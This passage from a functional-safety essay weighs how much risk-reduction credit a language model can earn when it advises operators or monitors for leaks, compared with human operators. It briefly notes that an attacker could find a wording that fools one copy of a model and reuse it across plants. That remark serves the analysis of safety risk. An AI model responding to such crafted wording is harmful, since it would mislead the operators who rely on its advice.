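Here w is the share of demands on which the advice is wrong, f is the operator's chance of failing after wrong advice, and g is the chance of failing after right advice. Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time and operators then fail 80% of the time. If right advice halves their usual failure rate from 10% to 5%, the total failure rate is 8.75%, slightly better than the usual 10%. If right advice makes no difference, the total is 13.5%, and the operator no longer earns a factor of 10.

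Multiplying the operator's 10% by the model's 5% to claim 0.5% would be a serious mistake. The result would be valid only if the operator caught the model's errors as reliably as if no advice had been given, but an adviser is meant to influence the decision.

### "The same can be said about humans"

In a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one engineer objected that nobody has prescribed measures for evaluating a language model's safety integrity, and that even its creators don't understand its behaviour. Jones (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, replied to both points that "the same can be said about humans."

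Nobody can inspect a human operator's reasoning, specify it completely or prove it correct, yet analysts still credit operators with reducing risk by a factor of 10. Opacity alone is therefore not enough to deny a model all credit. But the usual credit for operators only reaches the edge of SIL 1, so the comparison with operators does not justify certifying a model at that level. It also does not show that a 10% failure rate would be as well founded for a model as it is for an operator.

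One reply is that analysts have data on human error. HSL refers to established methods for assessing human reliability, and HSE likes to see an analysis of the operator's task. But operators may not keep this advantage over models. The usual 10% figure for human error is an assumption about operators in well-designed systems, not a measurement of the person on shift, and a frozen model's error rate is easier to measure. The owner can test the model on hundreds of notes in an afternoon, whereas an operator who sees hundreds of simulated leaks will start to expect them.

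Training and licensing are a better reason to treat people differently from models. An examiner can ask a few questions and infer what else a person knows, because we know which abilities usually go together in people. Someone who recognises a leak at the inlet flange will probably recognise one at the outlet. That inference is less safe for a language model, as GPT-5.2's sudden lapse in multiplication showed. Passing the operator's exam therefore proves less about a model than about a person, so the owner needs many more tests drawn from real use.

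The reply about accountability is weaker. An operator can lose a job or face prosecution, which may encourage care, but any benefit should already show up in the operator's failure rate. If a model reliably missed fewer leaks than operators do, the vessel would be safer even though nobody could punish the model. Someone still has to answer for the decision to use it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* warns that responsibility must remain clear when a system acts on a model's suggestions. The owner can keep it clear by naming the person who approves the model and its limits.

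Copies of a model share every fault, and this objection is harder to answer. If a hundred plants each have their own operators, one person's blind spot affects one plant, and a colleague on the next shift may notice the mistake. If all the plants use copies of one frozen model and one copy misjudges a note, the others will misjudge it too under the same conditions. An attacker who finds a wording that works at one plant can then use it at the others. People also share some mistakes, as the 27 student programmers did, but two people rarely share all of them.

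For a single decision on one vessel, a 10% chance of missing a leak is equally dangerous whether a person or a model makes the decision. The difference matters when an analyst counts the same model more than once. If one model both watches for leaks and advises the operator about them, claiming a risk reduction factor of 10 for each role would give a combined factor of 100. But a single misread note could make the model fail in both roles, so the owner could claim the factor of 10 only once.
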